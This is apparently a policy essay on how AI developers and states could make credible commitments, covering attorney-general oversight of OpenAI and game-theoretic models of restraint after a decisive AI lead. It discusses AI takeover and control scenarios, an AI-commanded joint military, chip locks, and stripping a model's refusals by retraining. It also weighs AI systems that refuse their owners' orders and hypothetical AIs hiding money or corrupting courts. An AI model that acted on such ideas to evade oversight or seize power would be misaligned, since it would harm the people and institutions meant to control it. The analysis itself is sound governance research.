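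OpenAI could also leave. It agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' other duties, and must give 21 days' notice before moving. Bonta could still supervise it after a move, because he also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. But California and Delaware both want to keep the company. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay among the concessions he had won. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) welcomed the deal partly because it strengthened Delaware's position in corporate governance. Delaware earns a large share of its revenue from companies that register there.

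California has even more to lose. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted 366 billion dollars of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite this dependence, but his successors may be more cautious, so the type shift problem applies to enforcers as well as promisers. States also face federal pressure, since President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

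However, a court has stronger powers over a charity than fines. It can remove directors, recover assets and void transactions, all without physical force, because shares and directorships are legal rights that exist only while courts recognise them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control over OpenAI "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but he had described Bonta's office as "a serious regulator of nonprofits" in The Markup (2025). Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing arguments about remedies against OpenAI when the jury returned its verdict.

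Hawaii's attorney general, Margery Bronster, showed in the 1990s that an attorney general can succeed against a very powerful charity. She investigated the trustees of the Bishop Estate, the state's largest private landowner, for enriching themselves and mismanaging its schools. A judge removed them in May 1999, but only after almost two years and a threat by the federal tax authority to end the estate's tax exemption. The state senate had voted Bronster out of office the week before the removal.

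Removing OpenAI's directors would be harder because its value depends so much on its staff. The Bishop Estate kept its land whoever ran it, but OpenAI's researchers could resign at any time. If a court appointed new directors and they ordered a long pause, they might face the same threat of resignations that defeated the board in 2023. Courts also work slowly. They can undo a sale of shares years later, but if OpenAI's agents do serious damage, a judge can only order compensation and try to prevent a repetition.

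## A state's promise not to exploit a decisive lead in AI

OpenAI has to answer to courts, but a government with far better AI than any other state would have no court above it. No government has had such a lead, but one that did would face the problem Schelling left open of how a nation about to acquire an absolutely potent weapon could credibly renounce it.

### Why rivals might attack first

Powell (2006) gives two reasons why states fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. Sometimes each side has private information about its strength and a reason to lie about it, so the other has to guess how much to offer. At other times, a state cannot commit to honouring a settlement later. This inability can cause war even if both sides know everything about each other, provided power is about to shift greatly and quickly.

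Suppose two states share benefits of 100 a year and have a discount factor of 0.9, so the stream is worth 1,000. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but the war destroys a fifth of it. Today each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 400 to each. Next year one of them will have AI that raises its chance of winning to 95 per cent. War will then be worth only 40 to the other state, and the rising state will have no reason to offer it more.

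By waiting, the declining state can get at most 100 this year and 40 from next year on, which is worth 136 today. War would give it 400, so it attacks. A settlement would have suited both states. If the rising state gave up this year's 100 and a third of everything afterwards, the declining state would still get 400, and the rising state would get 600. But next year the rising state could prevent a war by giving up only 4 per cent, so nobody believes that it would give up a third.

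Whether the declining state attacks depends on both the speed and the direction of the shift in power. If its chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent next year, it could get as much as 424 by waiting, so it would not attack.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) note that Powell treats the advantage of striking first as the same problem, since a state that waits may give that advantage to its opponent. They also argue that such theories explain why a war starts but not how fighting solves the problem, unless it destroys one side. With AI, the declining state might solve it for a while by destroying data centres and chip factories, which could make an attack more tempting than conquest would be.

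### Whether such a lead is possible

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to get its way against all others and keep doing so. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could promise not to exploit such an advantage, though they think it is unclear whether AI could produce one. To gain one, the leader would have to eliminate almost all of its rivals' ability to retaliate. If it could destroy or intercept 99 per cent of a rival's 500 nuclear warheads, five would still get through.

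The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted it to destroy the bombs first, and the talks failed.

A lead in AI might also be short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A small lead could grow quickly if AI systems speed up AI research, but nobody knows by how much.

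A rival can start a war even if it is wrong about all this. After Google's DeepMind built a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

Patell and Guest call an attack on another country's survival "trampling", and a policy of not trampling even when it would be easy "restraint". They argue that a promise of restraint doesn't have to be perfect, because rivals are unsure about several other things too. Suppose a rival would lose 20 from a preventive war and 100 from an American takeover. It will attack only if it thinks a takeover is more than 20 per cent likely. Say it puts the chance that a decisive lead is possible at 60 per cent, the chance that the United States would get one at 60 per cent, and the chance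 that it would then use it at 80 per cent. A takeover is then about 29 per cent likely, so the rival attacks. If the promise reduces only the last figure, to 50 per cent, the chance of a takeover falls to 18 per cent and the rival waits.

This margin would shrink as AI improved. If the first two figures rose to 95 per cent, the United States would have to convince its rival that the chance of an attack was no more than about 22 per cent.

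### Which costs make the promise credible

A government can try to support its promise by accepting a financial cost. The power shift problem is severe here, because rapid growth could make any sum that matters today trivial. The type shift problem is also severe, because the leaders will change, and even the same leaders may want more once domination is within reach. If each election carries a 10 per cent chance that an aggressive government replaces a restrained one, the chance over three elections is about 27 per cent. In the example, that risk is enough for a rival that is sure the lead is coming to attack a country it now considers harmless.

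Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from exploiting a lead over its rival, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either of them would lose 20 in a preventive war. The table shows how an aggressive government fares if it takes on a cost of 110 and its rival lets it gain the lead.

| Kind of cost | Example | If it tramples its rival | If it holds back |
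|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Money spent now on safeguards | −10 | −110 |
| Instalment | Inspections it must fund every year | −10 | −110 |
| Tying hands | A pledge that voters would punish it for breaking | −10 | 0 |
| Reducible | Assets it gets back if it behaves | −10 | 0 |

Sunk and instalment costs give a government no reason to hold back later, because it bears them whatever it does. They also don't show which governments are restrained. An aggressive government would accept a cost of up to 120 to seem restrained, because it would gain 100 and avoid a war that costs 20. A restrained one would accept a cost of up to 20, because it would just avoid the war. Only aggressive governments would accept a cost between 20 and 120, and both kinds would accept a smaller one.

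Tying hands can work because the government loses something only if it breaks its promise. If that loss is above 100, even an aggressive government does better by holding back, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces. A change of government would not matter either, unless the new leaders valued domination more than avoiding the loss.

A large enough cost could also reveal that a government is aggressive, but only if that government would rather fight now than have a lead it could not use. It might prefer to fight if it expected its rival to catch up and become dangerous. Such a government would refuse any cost above 120 and accept the war.

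A penalty this large has no obvious source. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other governments could refuse to deal with the United States again, but it might no longer need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert operations, but a law worded like a 2014 bill might not cover a first strike by AI systems. That bill would have made presidents consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. If Congress refused to approve a strike, it would also need people to enforce its decision, which would be harder if machines had replaced the soldiers and officials who could disobey the president.

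### A deposit that growth makes trivial

Patell and Guest give escrow as an example of a reducible cost. A third party holds American assets, and the United States loses them if it dominates anyone. Suppose a country that produces $30 trillion a year deposits $3 trillion, and domination would be worth $1.5 trillion to it. The country would lose twice what it gained by breaking its promise, so it has good reason to keep it.

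Now suppose AI doubles the country's output every year for five years, to 960 trillion dollars, and the gain from domination grows in proportion, to 48 trillion. The gain equals the deposit after the first year. After the fifth, it is sixteen times the deposit, which by then amounts to about one day's output.

The country could add to the deposit as it grew, but it would have to make the largest additions when it least needed anyone's trust. Patell and Guest mention depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. But a government determined to dominate others seems unlikely to give up that goal to get its artefacts back.

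They think AI chips are a better candidate. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The host would never have to return the chips, because otherwise the United States could wait to get them back and attack the next day. But the chips would deter the United States only while they remained a large share of its total. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

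A machine could replace the host, for example by cutting the power to military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

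### Removing the ability to attack

A foreclosure guarantee, as Patell and Guest call it, is a step after which the United States could not trample its rivals even if it wanted to. In principle, it would solve the power shift problem, because it doesn't rely on a penalty that growth could make trivial, and the type shift problem, because a new government could not reverse it.

One version of the promise uses what the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields in 1987, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and a rival might keep them from detecting a real one. Each government would also have reason to propose trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. But rivals would still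 have to be sure the United States was not building ordinary missiles elsewhere.

A state could also build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. Such a system might still help invent something that people could turn into a weapon, and a rule strict enough to prevent this would block much useful research. The system could also help design a successor without the restriction, so each system would have to refuse such work. Patell and Guest consider this refusal dangerous, because people may need to correct an AI system's goals after they have built it.

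### Sharing power before anyone knows who will win

A government could instead make its promise before it knows it will be ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a numerical explanation in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026).

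Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive lead. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that both have logarithmic utility, which means every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each 5,000 units, worth about 3.7, so both should much prefer to share.

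The table shows the least that each would accept instead of the gamble, and how much that would leave them to bargain over.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The United States would accept an equal split until it was about 92.5 per cent sure of winning. Delay reduces the amount left over even if nobody knows which way the odds will move. If the United States has a 50 per cent chance of winning today and will have either a 90 or a 10 per cent chance next year, that amount will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 in both cases.

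The argument depends on both governments disliking risk. If a government valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to it, and it would turn down 5,000. A leader who wanted total control for its own sake would also turn down the offer. The governments must also roughly agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and there would not be enough for both. This is Powell's information problem. Governments have often been that confident just before a war.

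The deal may stop binding the winner once one side is ahead, because the winner can then break it and take all 10,000 units. With logarithmic utility, breaking it raises the winner's utility only from 3.7 to 4. The winner would therefore keep the deal if it saw more than about a 7.5 per cent chance that cheating would fail and leave it with a single unit. But a winner that is sure of success sees no such risk, and neither sanctions nor a bad reputation would deter it.

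### Keeping the deal once one side is ahead

Forethought first suggests that both sides grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win. Each could answer small violations in kind, which makes the deal self-enforcing if both care enough about the future. This works only if each side can see how strong the other is and no single violation would be decisive.

The United States and the Soviet Union followed similar logic in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and left a much weaker Russia. A breakthrough in AI software would also be much easier to hide than a missile defence system.

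Scher and colleagues propose a stricter agreement that would prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead. The United States, China and their partners would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those above 10²², and track AI chips. If the limits held, power would not shift suddenly and nobody would have to promise restraint. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for this and that better training methods could make the limits less effective.

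Forethought also suggests that each country install AI systems that could damage it if it breaks the deal. In the example, the systems would have to destroy more than half of what the cheater ended up with. A penalty set as a share of everything the country owns would grow with its wealth, unlike a fixed deposit. But the country could disarm its own systems, as the Soviet leaders could have switched off Perimeter. The other country would have to check the systems' design and whether anyone had altered them since the last inspection.

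The two countries could also jointly build an impartial military commanded by AI systems. Forethought acknowledges that whoever captured this force would win everything. It hopes that a jointly designed AI commander would be hard to tamper with and easy to check, but nobody can yet reliably check what a large AI model will do. The force would also have to stay stronger than both countries, so it would need its own chips and researchers. As with Leskelä's arbitrator, neither country would still be the strongest actor.

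### Chips that enforce agreed rules

Many of these arrangements need a way to control what AI chips do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could report that a training run had stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything else about it, or block the run.

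If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports, and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The chip could be made to stop working unless it received a software update about every three months. If each update needed the signatures of several states, the United States could not remove a rule on its own.

A country that makes chips could still start producing unlocked ones, as Petrie and colleagues accept. Other countries would have to monitor its factories and look for secret data centres. They would also have to trust the locks, which could take several years to develop. A processor also can't detect what people will do with a result. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks much the same whether the owner means to fix them or exploit them.

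Petrie and colleagues estimate when a state would keep an agreement based on such chips. In one of their break-even cases, a cheater has a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, racing carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. If losing is worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times as much as keeping the agreement. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.28 times as much, and the state cheats. The chips can therefore slow a state's path to a decisive lead and warn others, but they would not bind a state that could win without them.

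### AI systems that refuse orders

Developers could also train AI systems to obey the law, or particular treaties, even when their owners order them not to. This would help most against secret or obvious breaches. If two AI companies agreed to share their future profits, each might fear that the other's AI would hide money or corrupt the courts, but a system that reliably obeyed the law would do neither.

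A state has more freedom because it makes its own laws and can lawfully leave many treaties. Its lawyers can also interpret existing law to permit what it wants to do. Patell and Guest recall that the American government argued in 2011 that its air strikes on Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and in 2018 that its strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. An AI system that accepted the government's reading of the law would have taken part in both sets of strikes. A system that relied on its own reading would be a judge over the government, which is what Hobbes objected to.

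Some developers publish documents, often called constitutions or model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. The one that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 told the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It covered the company's general-access models but not all its specialised ones. It also told Claude not to resist retraining, even if Anthropic was behaving very badly, so the company could remove the refusal by retraining the model.

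Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into such documents. Governments could check whether the published text had changed, but not whether the model followed it or whether a second model existed without the rule. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its refusals with a little more training. Locked chips might one day prove that a developer had trained a model to follow a particular constitution, but nobody has worked out how to do this while protecting the developer's secrets. A state whose supplier insisted on such a rule, as Anthropic insisted on its limits on military use, could look for another.

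Trained refusals are more useful against individuals than against a whole government or company. A general or an executive who wanted to seize power could not use a model that refused to help unless engineers retrained it first, and the engineers might refuse or warn others. The plotter would therefore depend on people again. If the government as a whole wanted to break its promise, it could order the retraining openly.

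### Binding the future to a bad agreement

The better these devices worked, the harder it would be to escape a bad agreement. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years or longer. Past rulers could not do this, because they died and their successors had different goals. The type shift problem makes promises unreliable, but it has also allowed people to abandon their predecessors' worst ideas.

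Forethought's equal split would give 5,000 units to each of two governments and nothing to anyone else, which shows how an agreement could be bad for people who had no say in it. Forethought prefers this to a world under one government because two would preserve more variety and people could compare them. That seems right, but other countries and the citizens of both powers might reasonably want a share.

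Forethought accepts that people may have to make such deals before they are wise enough to choose the terms. It discusses limiting how much anyone can sign away and letting agreements expire. But the parties might race to be the stronger one when an agreement expires, and the race could destroy the agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which was safer because nobody expected one country to dominate Antarctica by then.

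For deals between individuals, Forethought suggests letting an agreed future AI model cancel any that proved ill-conceived. If two states did the same, they would have to agree on a model that neither controlled, although the leading state would probably have built the best one. They could instead require both governments to approve any change, but then either could block a correction that the rest of the world needed.
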